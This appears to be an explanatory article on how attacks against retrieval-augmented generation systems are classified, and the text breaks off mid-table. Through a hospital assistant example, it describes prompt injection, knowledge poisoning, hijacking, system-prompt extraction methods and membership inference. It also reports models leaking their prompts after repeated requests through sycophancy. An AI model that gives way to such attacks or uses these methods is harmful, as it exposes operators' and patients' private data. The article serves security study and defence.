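# How attacks on retrieval-augmented generation systems are classified

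## What is a retrieval-augmented system, and who can interfere with it?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of giving a language model documents from an external store before it answers a question. On its own, a language model answers from its parameters, the numbers set during training. It therefore lacks information about a company's internal files or events after its training data ends, and may give fluent but false answers about either. With RAG, the operator keeps relevant documents in a knowledge base outside the model. The system finds the passages that best match each question and passes them to the model with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name, and operators now use the method in healthcare, finance and office software.

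Attackers can target the private documents in the system's knowledge base or the answers that depend on them. In *CONTROLNET*, Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025) sort these attacks into five classes: reconnaissance, data exfiltration, unauthorised access, knowledge poisoning and conversation hijacking. The classes differ largely in which part of the system an attacker can reach.

### From stored text to answer

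A retrieval-augmented system prepares its documents before anyone asks a question. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) call this stage indexing in *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG. The system takes raw documents from internal files or the web, cleans them and cuts them into chunks. An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A database stores the embeddings alongside the chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each.

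When a user submits a query, the system also converts it into an embedding, and a component called the retriever scores the chunks against it. A common score is the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If embeddings had only two numbers, a query at (0.8, 0.6) and a chunk at (0.5, 0.85) would score 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.91. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and large systems use an approximate search to avoid computing every score. The retriever then returns the k chunks with the highest scores, called the "top-k". The score does not take into account whether a chunk is true, who wrote it or who may read it.

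Next, the system assembles the context, meaning everything the model reads before answering. The context contains the retrieved chunks, the user's query and the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions and normally stays hidden from users. The language model, in this role called the generator, writes the answer from the context. In compact form:

$$\text{answer} = f(q,\, p,\, r(q))$$

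Here q is the query, p the system prompt, r the retriever and f the generator. This slightly simplifies the formula that Yao and colleagues use, in which the retriever also receives the system prompt. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) write the retriever as R(q, D), with the knowledge base D as an explicit input. The short form r(q) omits D, but D matters for security because someone who adds a document to it can change r(q) without changing the query, the system prompt or the models.

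An experiment by Lewis and colleagues illustrates how much a model's answers can depend on D. They built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy, then asked the same model who held each of 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between those dates. With the index that matched the year, the model named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the other index, it named 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders correctly.

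Lewis and colleagues presented this as a convenience, since an operator can update the system without retraining anything. They described its memory as both human-readable and "human-writable". An attacker who can write to the index can change the system in the same way. The experiment shows that answers follow the stored text, but it replaced the entire index, which is a far bigger change than most attackers could make. It doesn't show how little text it takes to change an answer. Answers also depend on what the generator learned in training. On one set of test questions, the system was right 11.8% of the time even when no retrieved document contained the answer.

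### A hospital assistant

Yao and colleagues built a dataset with local hospitals to test for unauthorised access. It covers four staff roles: medical practitioners, financial accountants, logistics administrators and human resources managers. Each role has 5,000 question-and-answer pairs with accompanying passages.

To illustrate the mechanism, suppose a much smaller hospital has one assistant that serves all four roles from a single knowledge base of six chunks, with k = 3. A logistics administrator asks when the ultrasound scanner was last repaired. The contents and scores below are invented.

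| Chunk | Content | Who may read it | Score for this query |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | Repair log: ultrasound scanner recalibrated on 4 March | Logistics | 0.91 |
| d2 | Maintenance schedule: scanners need inspection every six months | Logistics | 0.78 |
| d3 | Accounts for March: equipment repair costs and total revenue | Finance | 0.62 |
| d4 | Patient note: findings of an abdominal ultrasound | Clinicians | 0.57 |
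| d5 | Personnel file: a nurse's salary and home address | Human resources | 0.15 |
| d6 | Visiting hours for all wards | Everyone | 0.11 |

The retriever returns d1, d2 and d3, so the other three chunks never reach the model. The system puts the returned chunks into the context with the question and a system prompt instructing the model to answer staff briefly from the documents supplied. The generator finds the date in d1 and answers "4 March".

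The query is harmless and the answer is correct, but the context retrieved for this user includes a finance record they have no right to read. Chunk d3 scored well because it mentions equipment repairs, and this toy assistant does not check roles before retrieving. The revenue figure stayed out of the answer only because the question did not call for it. If the operator had set k to 4, the context would also have included a patient's note.

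### Who can read and write what

Three parties touch such a system: its users, the suppliers of its documents and its operator.

A user writes the query and reads the answer. Users normally cannot see the system prompt or browse the knowledge base, so they can learn about either only from the answers. An attacker in this position is an adversarial client.

Suppliers write to the knowledge base. In the hospital, they might include the technician who files repair reports, a manufacturer whose manuals the hospital imports, or anyone who can edit a web page that the system collects. An attacker who can place documents this way is an adversarial collector. Yao and colleagues assume this attacker has elevated privileges and can directly manipulate the stored documents. Tran and colleagues consider "insert-only" access more realistic, where the attacker can add documents, for instance by editing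 a public site, but cannot read or delete existing ones. An attack that succeeds with insert-only access is more worrying because it needs no insider.

The operator writes the system prompt, chooses the retriever and the generator, sets k and decides what enters the knowledge base. It can also read everything, including any logs of past questions and answers. An operator is usually an organisation with many employees, so it can't be treated simply as the defender. Bodea and colleagues point out that staff in technical and non-technical departments may have unrestricted access to all stored documents. Someone with editing rights can change a document's tags by mistake, causing the retriever to miss the document or rank it wrongly. Stored conversations are also a risk because they may hold a second copy of any private text in the answers.

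One person can also hold two of these positions. A clinician whose notes go into the index and who also queries the assistant is both a supplier and a user. A hostile clinician in this position could plant a document and then query the system to see whether it surfaces. "Client" and "collector" therefore better describe capabilities than kinds of people.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. The US standards body NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and works through the same interface as ordinary users. Gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and researchers study them mainly to learn what a worst-case attacker could do.

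For RAG, it makes sense to apply these terms to each component separately, as Tran and colleagues do. If the hospital uses a retriever that anyone can download, an attacker can run a copy and test how well a planted document would score. The attacker then has white-box access to the retriever, even if the generator is accessible only through a commercial service and remains a black box.

The terms vary somewhat across papers, so results under the same label may not be comparable. Tran and colleagues' black-box attacker can typically see which documents the retriever returns and in what order, whereas a hospital user may see only the final answer. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) counts even partial access to the internals as white-box and treats knowledge of the data separately. Under its scheme, a former employee who remembers the wording of d5 but has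 only an ordinary login would be a black-box attacker, though a better-informed one than a stranger.

### What an attack can damage

Security engineers usually describe the harm from an attack in terms of three properties:

- **Confidentiality** means that only people with authorisation can read the information. If the nurse's salary in d5 reaches the logistics administrator, the hospital has lost confidentiality.
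- **Integrity** means that nobody can alter or destroy information without authority. A false repair date that the assistant repeats as fact is a loss of integrity.
- **Availability** means that legitimate users get timely and reliable access. A planted document that makes the assistant refuse every question about scanners damages availability.

NIST notes that research on attacks against machine learning tends to say "privacy" where traditional security says "confidentiality".

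Two of these properties, confidentiality and integrity, cover more in RAG than their definitions suggest. Confidentiality covers the existence of a document as well as its wording. Arzanipour and colleagues give the example of an attacker who questions a medical assistant to find out whether a particular diagnosis appears in its index. The attacker could learn something about a named patient even if the assistant never displayed the record. Integrity also covers the system's behaviour. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an integrity attack as one that pushes the system to produce, retrieve or act on content the attacker has chosen. An attacker can do that by adding a seventh chunk without changing the original six.

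### What retrieval adds

Even without a knowledge base, a language model can reproduce private text memorised in training, and users can persuade it to produce harmful content. Xu and colleagues count a risk as specific to RAG only if the external knowledge carries the threat, creates an entry point that a model used through prompts alone would lack, or makes the threat substantially more persistent, transferable or far-reaching. Coaxing the hospital's model into writing abuse does not exploit a RAG vulnerability, because the same request would work with an empty knowledge base.

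Stored text that reaches the model without passing through the user does meet the test. The logistics administrator typed one question, and three chunks that the administrator had not written and might never see entered the context with it. This is dangerous because, as NIST explains, language models do not receive data and instructions through separate channels. NIST compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs commands that someone has slipped into ordinary input. If a repair report contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may therefore follow it. Planting such a sentence is called indirect prompt injection. Xu and colleagues observe that the attacker need not touch the model or the prompt that the user sees. Until someone removes the planted text, it can enter the context of any user's later query that comes close enough to it.

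Retrieval also makes it possible for a single query to expose private text. A model alone can reveal a record only if it has memorised it. In the hospital, the index contains the nurse's address word for word, and a question close enough in meaning to d5 will bring it into the context, where the generator only has to copy it. This can happen without an attacker. Bodea and colleagues describe how a question about financial agreements between companies could unintentionally reveal contract terms, and how employees put personal details into files without realising that a RAG system will later index them.

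An attacker's query may look ordinary. One malicious request in Yao and colleagues' hospital dataset is for the hospital's equipment spending and total revenue on a given day. It counts as malicious because it comes from a medical practitioner rather than an accountant, for whom it would be routine.

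## What are the five classes of attack, and how are they told apart?

Yao and colleagues class the practitioner's request as unauthorised access, meaning an attempt to obtain documents that belong to another user or role. It is one of three attacks that they attribute to the adversarial client and group under the heading "data breaching risk". The other two are reconnaissance, in which the client probes the system to learn about its set-up and instructions, and data exfiltration, in which the client extracts private content from the knowledge base.

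Their other heading, "data poisoning risk", covers two attacks by the adversarial collector. In knowledge poisoning, the collector plants documents so that the system presents false or harmful content as fact. In conversation hijacking, the planted content diverts the model from the user's task to the attacker's. The operator appears in the scheme only as the defender.

### Three questions that separate the classes

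Yao and colleagues present the classes as a two-level list, but the answers to three questions are enough to generate it.

**Can the attacker query the system, or write to its knowledge base?** *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also makes this distinction. It assumes an attacker who can add documents but cannot alter users' queries, since it counts altering queries as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules).

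**Is the target secrecy or correctness?** In this scheme the answer follows from the previous one, since clients attack confidentiality and collectors attack integrity. The scheme leaves out the other two combinations. A collector could use write access to breach secrecy by planting a document with instructions for the model to include private records in its answers. A client could use query access to corrupt answers by typing false claims into a system that saves conversations and later retrieves from them.

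The five classes differ mainly in what the attacker takes or changes. A client may want the system's set-up, its private content or another user's documents. A collector may want to change the facts in an answer or the task the model carries out.

The table applies the scheme to the hospital assistant. Suppose the hospital now also lets visitors use it to check visiting hours.

| Class | Attacker | Access needed | Target | Test of success | In the hospital |
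|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Client | Sending queries | Secrecy of the set-up | The attacker learns the system prompt or other details of the system | A user questions the assistant until it reveals its instructions |
| Data exfiltration | Client | Sending queries | Secrecy of private content | Private content reaches the attacker | A visitor obtains the nurse's home address from d5 |
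| Unauthorised access | Client with a role | Sending queries as a legitimate user | Secrecy of other users' documents | The attacker obtains data outside their own permissions | A medical practitioner obtains the revenue figure in d3 |
| Knowledge poisoning | Collector | Adding documents | Correctness of facts | A user receives the planted falsehood | A supplier plants a false repair date, and the assistant repeats it |
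| Conversation hijacking | Collector | Adding documents | Correctness of the task | The answer serves the attacker's goal instead of the user's request | A supplier's document makes the assistant answer repair questions with an advertisement |

Exfiltration and unauthorised access can overlap, because the first depends on whether the content is private and the second on who may read it. If the hospital treats "visitor" as a role, the visitor who obtains the nurse's address has done both.

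Poisoning and hijacking are also similar. In their experiments, Yao and colleagues began both kinds of planted document with sentences resembling the user's query, so that the retriever would return them. They then added misinformation from a collection of fake news for poisoning, and passages that draw the model's attention to a different topic for hijacking. The hijacking passages came from HijackRAG, an attack published in 2024. How the documents reached the context therefore does not distinguish the two attacks.

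### The assumed order of attacks

According to Yao and colleagues, an adversarial client begins with reconnaissance, which supplies information for the thefts that follow. This is plausible, because an attacker who has read the system prompt knows which instructions a malicious query has to get around, and may also learn what kinds of documents the system holds.

They call unauthorised access an "extended version" of data exfiltration because it adds permissions. Several clients use a system with private documents, each client is allowed to read a different subset, and the attacker is one of those clients. The attacker can use the same technique as in data exfiltration, which may be no more than a plain question.

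Their experiments do not test whether reconnaissance makes the later attacks more successful. For exfiltration, they used a language model to write 1,000 malicious prompts, 100 for each of ten attack types, and they do not describe using a leaked system prompt to improve them. Some of their examples of unauthorised access clearly need no preparation, so keeping the system prompt secret would not prevent them. In one, a financial accountant asks how many pieces of equipment the hospital repaired yesterday, which only logistics administrators are allowed to know.

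The order also applies only to attacks by clients. Reconnaissance would help a collector too, for instance by showing which retriever to test planted documents against. It therefore seems better to treat reconnaissance as a possible aid to any of the other four attacks than as the first stage of two of them.

### A scheme drawn up for a firewall

*CONTROLNET* mainly proposes a firewall, a filter between the retriever and the generator that inspects queries and retrieved documents. The five classes are the threats the firewall is meant to stop. Yao and colleagues call their taxonomy "comprehensive", but they did not derive it from a systematic review of known attacks.

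Yao and colleagues cite only 11 different works in defining the five classes. They give one citation each for unauthorised access and conversation hijacking, and two of their three citations for knowledge poisoning are to versions of the same paper. By comparison, for *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched three databases for studies of RAG defences, found 8,978 separate records, obtained 824 full texts and kept 118 studies. Their review sorts defences, so its categories can't directly replace the five classes, but readers can see what the search covered and what it excluded. A short list by specialists may still capture the main threats, but it is weak evidence that there are no other classes.

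The scheme's purpose also affects which attacks it includes. A firewall can act only on text that passes through it, and all five attacks reach the generator in a query or a retrieved document. An attack that takes another route would matter little to someone designing a firewall.

Yao and colleagues exclude large networks of agents from the firewall's scope. Agents are language models that take actions and exchange messages with tools or other models, often without waiting for a person's next question. The firewall was designed for a simpler sequence in which a user asks and the system answers. They state this as a limit of the firewall, but it probably applies to the classes as well. If one agent's answer becomes another agent's stored document, an attacker with permission only to ask questions may be able to write to a knowledge base, which would make the distinction between client and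 collector much less useful to an operator.

### Four tests of a taxonomy

Security researchers faced a similar problem with attacks on computer networks in the 1990s, when organisations described incidents in ways that were hard to compare. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) proposed a shared vocabulary and said that the categories of a satisfactory taxonomy should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful.

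For attacks on RAG, these properties reduce to four practical tests. The classes should not overlap, they should cover the known attacks, two people should classify the same attack the same way, and the classes should guide defence. The third test combines "unambiguous" with "repeatable". This section omits acceptance because it depends on how a field receives a scheme over many years. Howard and Longstaff expected any taxonomy to fall short on some properties, so failing one test is not a reason to discard a scheme.

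#### Do the classes overlap?

Howard and Longstaff found that the entries in lists of attack names usually overlap. For example, "virus" and "logic bomb" (code that does damage when some condition is met) often appear as separate entries, but a virus can contain a logic bomb. They also noted that real attackers combine methods, so a complete attack may belong in several categories no matter how carefully someone defines the categories.

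For RAG, an analyst can manage this second difficulty by classifying each step separately. If a client extracts the system prompt and then uses it to steal a personnel file, the first step is reconnaissance and the second is exfiltration. The visitor who obtains the nurse's address is harder to classify because a single step fits two classes.

*Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) accepts overlap and gives each attack every label that applies, on the grounds that a single dominant label would hide combinations. Whether overlap is a problem depends on how the labels are used. Two labels on the visitor's query would be harmless in a catalogue of attacks, but they would inflate a count of incidents unless the person counting allowed for them.

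#### Do they cover the known attacks?

An attacker who obtains the knowledge base's stored embeddings can use a trained decoder to reconstruct the original text, without sending a query or planting a document. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ye and colleagues (2025) in which text reconstructed from unprotected embeddings scored 83 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap in wording. In the hospital, a technician who copied the database could recover much of the personnel file. The harm resembles data exfiltration, but the five-class scheme limits that class to what a client extracts through queries.

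The list of attackers also omits the people who run or host the system. Among the 118 defence studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 13 assume an operator with full access to the system's internals, and 6 consider a service provider that takes part in running it. Most of the studies do assume attackers similar to the scheme's two adversaries, the client and the collector. Of the 118, 47 include an outsider who can only send queries and read answers, 39 include someone who can write to the knowledge base, and 16 include an authorised user.

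Attacks on availability have no class of their own either. The planted document that blocks questions about scanners, for example, would be hard to place among the five classes. It diverts the model from the user's task, as hijacking does, but the attacker may have no other task for the model. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on language models in general, has a separate category for service disruption, with 26 subtypes.

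#### Can two people apply them alike?

Researchers can measure this by having two people classify the same items independently. Simple percentage agreement is misleading because two people will sometimes agree by chance, especially if one category is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

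Liu and colleagues had two annotators sort each of their 118 studies by the kind of outcome it measured. The annotators agreed on 89.8% of the studies, with a kappa of 0.867, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about 23%. On a vaguer question, how a study's evidence related to copyright and ownership, annotators agreed on 74.3% of the 824 full texts, with a kappa of 0.546. Every annotator had first passed a calibration test, so untrained readers would probably agree less often.

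Yao and colleagues report no such exercise for their five classes, and research teams already disagree about one attack, HijackRAG. Yao and colleagues use it as their test case for conversation hijacking, whereas Xu and colleagues list it under knowledge poisoning because they sort attacks by the point where the attacker first intervenes. Each label follows the rules of its own scheme, but a reader can't compare figures for "poisoning" across the two papers without checking which attacks each includes.

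#### Do they guide defence?

A class guides defence if an operator who knows that an attack belongs to it also knows what to do. Howard and Longstaff criticised schemes that sort attacks only by result, such as corruption, leakage or denial of service, because so few categories give little insight. The division into data breaching and data poisoning has the same weakness. It counts a leaked system prompt and a leaked revenue figure both as breaches, whereas the five classes separate them. The hospital could prevent harm from the first by keeping secrets out of the prompt, and could prevent the second by checking the user's role before retrieving d3.

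They may still be too broad. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removes passages copied from protected documents, using an attacker who could send three queries and adapt each one to the previous answer. Without the filter, the attacker got a system running Qwen3-8B to display a copied passage of at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for 55% of 40 test items. The filter cut this to zero, but the share of hidden facts that the attacker recovered fell only from 60% to 48.3%, because the model could still paraphrase them. Both outcomes count as data exfiltration, so an operator who measured only copied text would wrongly conclude that the filter had stopped it.

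## What can an attacker learn by probing, and when does probing become exfiltration?

Reconnaissance is the only one of the five classes aimed at the system's own set-up. Yao and colleagues define it as an attack in which a client who cannot see inside the system sends it a sequence of queries, Q = {q₁, …, qₙ}, chosen to reveal as much as possible:

$$I^{*} = \max_{Q}\ \text{InfoGain}(\text{system},\, Q)$$

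Here I* is the information the attacker obtains. The formal definition gives the goal as extracting the system prompt, although the accompanying description also includes the system's functions and weaknesses. Yao and colleagues do not explain how to calculate InfoGain, so the formula states an aim but cannot be used to compare two attacks.

### How attackers recover a system prompt

A model can copy any part of its context, including the system prompt, into an answer, so the simplest attack is to ask for the system prompt. Many developers instruct the model not to reveal it, and attackers then disguise the request, for example as a translation or formatting task.

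Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, replaced this guesswork with an automated search. The attacker first collects sample system prompts and gives them to a stand-in model on their own computer. The search then looks for a query that makes the stand-in repeat its prompt, by minimising this loss:

$$L(a) = -\sum_{s} \frac{1}{n_s} \log \Pr(s \mid s \oplus a)$$

Here a is the attack query, s is a sample prompt of $n_s$ tokens, and s ⊕ a is the prompt followed by the query. A low loss means the stand-in is likely to output its prompt word for word. The search targets only the first few tokens of each prompt at first and gradually adds more, because a model that has started repeating a text tends to continue.

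The attacker then sends several of these queries to the real application and keeps what the answers have in common. If the application blocks answers containing its prompt, the attacker can ask for a disguised version, such as the words in reverse order, and undo the change afterwards. Hui and colleagues tested 50 applications on Poe, a platform that hosts chatbots, and recovered the exact system prompt of 68% of them, compared with 20% using handwritten queries from earlier research.

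Persistence can also work without any optimisation. Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, added a leakage request to an ordinary question about news, finance, law or medicine. In the next turn, they told the model it had forgotten to follow the request, and they repeated the request. This exploits sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way when a user challenges it. The average success rate across ten models rose from 17.7% after the first turn to 86.2% after the second, and the rate for GPT-4 rose from 1.6% to 99.9%.

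### How much newer systems reveal

Developers have since replaced most of those models, but leakage remains common. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 1,200 public applications, 200 on each of six commercial platforms. They sent each attack query ten times. A leak that a developer could not confirm counted only if at least seven of the ten answers agreed in content and two researchers judged it genuine. By this standard, 1,064 applications (89%) leaked, with rates from 81% to 93.5% across the platforms. About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction against disclosure.

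A leak may give the attacker only part of the prompt. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, built an AI agent that chooses among 28 extraction techniques according to what has worked so far. They report success on all 41 commercial models they tested in January 2026, but success meant only that a model's answers were sufficiently similar to one another. Of the recovered prompts, 2% were word-for-word copies and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and generic guidelines.

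Agreement between answers also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one, so a model can repeat the same error every time. Still, when Zheng and colleagues attacked systems whose prompts they knew, agreement and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94.

The study also tested four leading models of the time (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast) with known prompts. Without a defence, the average similarity in meaning between the real and extracted prompts was 0.719, where 1 is a perfect match. An instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered it only to 0.676, and a detailed description of known attacks lowered it to 0.587.

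Similarity scores can mislead. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a prompt that tells an agent to check a calendar and summarise events. A false version telling the agent to refuse both tasks scored 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, while a correct version in different words scored 27. BERTScore, which compares embeddings, also ranked the false version higher.

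Long prompts are harder to recover. Li, Lin and colleagues tested 150 prompts, ranging from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, all on the older model GPT-4o. An existing attack recovered less as the prompts became longer and more structured, and hiding everything except the final answer also weakened it. Their own attack, which reconstructs a prompt section by section, recovered 31% of the important terms on average, compared with 20% for the best of five earlier methods. These results suggest that an attacker can learn something about most systems' instructions, but that a complete copy is much harder to get.

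Li, Lin and colleagues also provide some evidence that a stolen prompt helps with later attacks, which Yao and colleagues assume but do not test. Adding a stolen prompt to a prompt injection raised the injection's success rate by 6.67 percentage points, even when the stolen prompt came from the weakest extraction method. But the injections with the stolen prompt were also worded differently from those without it, which may explain some of the gain. The experiment doesn't show whether a stolen prompt helps an attacker extract documents.

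### Why telling the model to keep quiet often fails

Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens as it writes each new one. In three small open models, successful attacks coincided with low attention to the defensive instruction and high attention to the attacker's query, starting from the first token of the answer. The query's raw scores were only slightly higher, but the exponential step that converts scores into weights greatly enlarged the difference.

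This pattern alone does not prove that the shift in attention causes the leak. Yang and colleagues trained a defence to restore attention to the instruction, and leakage fell. But the training also rewarded refusals directly, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

Stronger defences often make the system less useful. One approach replaces the written system prompt with learned numbers that steer the model the same way, leaving no text to copy. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this reduced leakage to between 1.1 and 2.0 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.3 to 7.1 for defensive instructions. Answers to ordinary questions were also rated lower, at 4.0 to 5.3 compared with 6.0 to 7.6. Operators can also screen queries. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a classifier that gives each query a risk score between 0 and 1. It works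 well on simple requests but has trouble with attackers who adapt over several turns.

### Is a particular document in the knowledge base?

Membership inference means working out from a system's answers whether a particular document is in its knowledge base. It is hard to classify because a successful attacker learns one fact about a document and gets none of its text. The attacker usually has the text already and uses it to write the queries.

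That one fact can still be sensitive, as in the earlier example of an attacker checking a medical assistant's index for a diagnosis. The same technique can also be used legitimately. *Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2024) presents it as a way for data producers to check whether someone has put their work into a RAG system.

Arzanipour and colleagues define the attack as a guessing game between an attacker and a challenger who runs the system:

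1. The challenger flips a fair coin and chooses a knowledge base. On heads, the challenger picks a target document from inside the knowledge base, and on tails from outside it.
2. The attacker submits a query. The challenger retrieves the top-k documents and generates an answer.
3. The challenger gives the attacker the query, the answer and the target document.
4. The attacker guesses which way the coin landed, and wins if the guess is correct.

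A system protects membership if, for every target document, no efficient attacker can win noticeably more or less often than half the time.

The order of the steps makes this a weak test. The attacker has to submit the query before seeing the target document, so they can't tailor the query to it. In a large knowledge base, such a query would rarely retrieve the target, so the answer would usually reveal almost nothing about it. The game also allows only one query. A system could pass the test and still be vulnerable to a real attacker, who knows the target from the start and can ask many questions. A better version would reveal the document first and let the attacker choose each query after reading the previous answer.

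### Three ways to test for membership

The simplest membership attack is to ask the system whether a given text appears in its context. *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024) claims to propose the first membership attack designed for RAG. Later methods rely less on the model to report what its context contains.

*Generating Is Believing* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents S2MIA, which uses the first half of the target document as a query. If the document is in the knowledge base, the answer should closely resemble the original text. The test can be wrong because a model may produce a similar answer from its training, or paraphrase a document it has retrieved.

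The mask-based attack of Liu, Zhang and Long tests whether a document is in the knowledge base. A small language model picks out words in the document that would be hard to guess, and the attacker blanks them out and asks the system to supply them. The remaining text is similar enough to the original to retrieve it if the knowledge base contains it. On a set of medical conversations, the system filled in about 90% of the blanks for documents in the knowledge base and 20% for the others.

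Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, made the queries look like ordinary questions. Their interrogation attack uses one language model to write 30 yes-or-no questions about the target document and another to answer them from its text. Each query begins with a short description of the document's subject, so that the retriever will find it. The attacker compares the system's answers with the correct ones and calculates a score:

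$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{1}[r_i = g_i] - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[r_i = \text{unknown}]\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is the system's answer, $g_i$ is the correct answer, and λ is the penalty for "I don't know". The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For example, if λ = 0.5, then 24 correct answers, four "I don't know" answers and two wrong ones give a score of (24 − 0.5 × 4)/30, or about 0.73. The attacker decides what counts as a high score by running the same test on documents known to be absent.

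Naseh and colleagues compared the attacks on three collections of scientific and medical documents, using four generators. Each test used 1,000 documents from the knowledge base and 1,000 from outside it. The table reports AUROC, the chance that an attack scores a random document from inside the knowledge base above a random one from outside. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column shows how often a detector based on GPT-4o flagged the queries.

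| Attack | What the attacker sends | AUROC | Queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2MIA | First half of the document | 0.680–0.825 | 62.6% |
| Mask-based | The document with words blanked out | 0.710–0.909 | 92.8% |
| Interrogation | 30 yes-or-no questions | 0.927–0.995 | 1.2% |

Li, Liu and colleagues reported that S2MIA performed strongly compared with five existing attacks. It did worse when Naseh and colleagues ran it without access to the generator's word probabilities and on a system that rewrites each query before retrieval.

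The interrogation attack costs less than two cents per document, and its questions are hard to distinguish from genuine ones. A commercial filter flagged 5% of them, compared with 12.6% of real questions to a medical chatbot. The attack works less well when the generator can answer from its training without the document. The experiment removed near-copies of the absent documents from the knowledge base, but a real hospital may store several versions of the same form, so a high score there might show only that a very similar document is in the index.

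### What a positive result is worth

A membership test can look accurate even if most of the matches it reports are wrong. Suppose a test detects 80% of the documents that are in the knowledge base and wrongly flags 10% of those that are not. The attacker has 1,000 records and believes 5% of them are in the hospital's index.

Of the 50 records that are there, the test flags 40. Of the 950 that are not, it flags 95. Only 40 of the 135 flagged records are therefore in the index:

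$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.05}{0.80 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95} \approx 0.30$$

A positive result raises the probability that a record is in the index from 5% to about 30%, which is a real loss of privacy but far from proof. If half the records had been in the index, as in Naseh and colleagues' experiments, the same result would have raised the probability to 89%.

Reducing false positives makes a positive result much more informative. At a false positive rate of 1%, the interrogation attack detected between 26% and 91% of the documents in the knowledge base, depending on the collection and generator. With the same 5% starting probability, a document that tested positive would have a 58% to 83% chance of being in the knowledge base. The mask-based attack sometimes detected more documents at this false positive rate. On one collection with Llama 3.1 as the generator, it detected 48%, compared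 with 29% for the interrogation attack.

### Can noise in the retriever hide a document?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a system's output. A randomised process M satisfies it if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record, and any set of outputs S:

$$\Pr[M(X) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X') \in S] + \delta$$

A small ε means the two datasets produce similar outputs, and δ allows a small probability of failure. Arzanipour and colleagues propose applying this guarantee to the retriever, which adds random noise to each document's relevance score and returns the k documents with the highest noisy scores. The generator receives only those documents and the query, so it cannot reveal more about the rest of the knowledge base than the retriever did.

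They conclude that a membership test's true and false positive rates can differ by at most δ. This does not follow from the definition, because it leaves out ε. Write T for the true positive rate and F for the false positive rate. Applying the definition to the outputs that the attacker labels "present" gives T ≤ e^ε F + δ. Applying it to the outputs labelled "absent" gives 1 − F ≤ e^ε(1 − T) + δ. Together these imply:

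$$T - F \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

With ε = 1 and δ close to zero, the guarantee allows a test's true and false positive rates to differ by up to 46 percentage points, for example 73% and 27%. The limit that Arzanipour and colleagues state holds only if ε is zero.

Adding noise to the scores has a more basic problem. Suppose a query retrieves the nurse's personnel file, d5, 60% of the time when the file is in the knowledge base. If the hospital deletes the file, the chance of retrieving it is zero however much noise the retriever adds, because noise can only reorder the documents that are stored. The definition then requires 0.6 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, so δ must be at least 0.6. The proposed retriever therefore satisfies the definition with a small δ only if it almost never returns any particular document.

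Repeated queries would weaken even a valid guarantee because, in the simplest accounting, the ε and δ of separate queries add up. An ε of 0.1 limits the difference between the rates to about 5 percentage points for one query. Over the 30 questions of an interrogation attack, the total ε is 3 and the limit rises to about 90 points. An attacker might not get close to that limit, but the guarantee would no longer rule it out. To keep the total low, the operator would have to restrict the number of queries and prevent attackers from using several accounts.

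Stronger privacy also conflicts with the purpose of retrieval. The scanner's repair date appears only in d1. If the system had to give almost the same answers with or without d1, it could not reliably answer "4 March".

### Where probing ends

One possible rule counts learning about the system as reconnaissance and learning about its documents as exfiltration. Another goes by the amount revealed, counting small clues as reconnaissance and substantial content as exfiltration. The two rules often classify the same attack differently.

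| What the attacker learns | Rule by object | Rule by amount |
|---|---|---|
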